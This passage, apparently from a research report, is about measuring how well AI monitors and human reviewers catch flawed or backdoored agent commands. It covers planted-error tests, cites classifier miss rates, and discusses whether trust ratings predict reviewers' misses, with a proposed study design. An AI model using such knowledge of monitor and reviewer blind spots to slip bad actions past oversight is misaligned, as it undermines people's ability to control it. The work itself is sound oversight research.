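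Pistillo and colleagues propose a similar test for AI companies. Someone would plant flaws, such as code with a hidden backdoor, across all of the agents' work and count how many got past both the AI monitors and the human reviewers. Companies already test the monitors this way. After Anthropic strengthened its classifier, the share of planted attacks it missed fell from 12% to 7%. But Pistillo and colleagues know of no published test of the people who review what such monitors flag.

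Software that planted errors in an agent's work would have to remove each one before it could do harm. It would also have to tell the user quickly that the error was planted, or the user would blame the agent for a mistake it did not make and trust it less than it deserved.

A few planted errors also give little information about how well one person reviews. A reviewer who catches 17% of them has a 16% chance of missing ten in a row, and a reviewer who catches 5% has a 60% chance. Planting more would give a better estimate but could change how people review. In a mammography task that Caruso and colleagues describe, feedback that exaggerated people's misses made them report too many targets. Planted cases can still be useful for measuring detection even when they don't improve it, as in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*.

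Even a well-run test measures what reviewers can catch, which may be more than they catch in ordinary work. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) makes this point about controlled tests of oversight in AI research. Pistillo and colleagues expect such tests to overstate how much reviewers catch in practice, because people behave differently when they suspect they are being tested.

### Whether reported trust predicts missed errors

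None of the agent studies described so far gives a correlation between people's trust ratings and the errors they missed, so it is unclear whether asking users how much they trust an agent, which would be much easier than planting errors, could show that oversight is failing. Muir and Moray found that operators monitored automation less when they trusted it more, which links trust to checking but not to missed errors. In Anthropic's trial with analysts, trust in AI did not reliably change how much people followed the agent, though the agent's choices in that trial were defensible rather than wrong.

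Developers with opposite habits can also give an agent a high trust rating. One trusts it after reading hundreds of its commands and finding them sound, while another trusts it because they have read none and noticed no problems. Only the second is likely to miss the next bad command. Approval rates may not distinguish the two, because both developers may approve nearly every command.

Even if a study found that users with higher trust ratings missed more errors, the missed errors could have raised any ratings taken at the end of the study, because users count errors they miss as successes. A trust rating can serve as a warning only if it is taken before the errors occur. Researchers should also compare it with the same person's earlier ratings, since some people's trust swings widely while others' stays low throughout.

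### What a predictive study would have to record

A study that could test these signs would follow the same people for months while they used agents for their ordinary work. It would need at least the following records:

| Record | Why researchers need it |
|---|---|
| Every command, including those that ran without a prompt, with the time and the model version | To separate changes in the user from changes in the agent |
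| Each decision, how long it took and which details the user opened | To compare the time spent with the amount there was to read |
| Every change to standing permissions | To find out whether permissions broaden before errors get through |
| Planted errors of several kinds | To measure the hit rate |
| Refusals of commands known to be harmless | To measure the false-alarm rate, and so d′ |
| Real errors, including those found months later | To check whether planted errors stand in for real ones |
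| Ratings of trust and confidence, taken before the user learns the outcome | To test whether the ratings predict misses |
| The user's workload and what an error would cost | To tell complacency from a sensible choice to check less |

To find out whether the fall from 17% to 5% happens within individuals, the researchers would have to place the planted errors at random, so that each person met some early in a session and some late. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall of that size, they would need roughly 105 planted errors early in sessions and another 105 late. At one planted error per 100 prompts, that means about 21,000 prompts. A large team could answer that many within weeks, but one developer might take months.

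Researchers would then have to test any promising sign on people whose records they had not used to find it. With seven signs and many ways to define each, some would appear to predict missed errors by chance. Researchers would also have to keep users in the study who switch off their prompts partway through. Leaving them out would remove the people who had given up the most oversight and make the group look more careful than it was.
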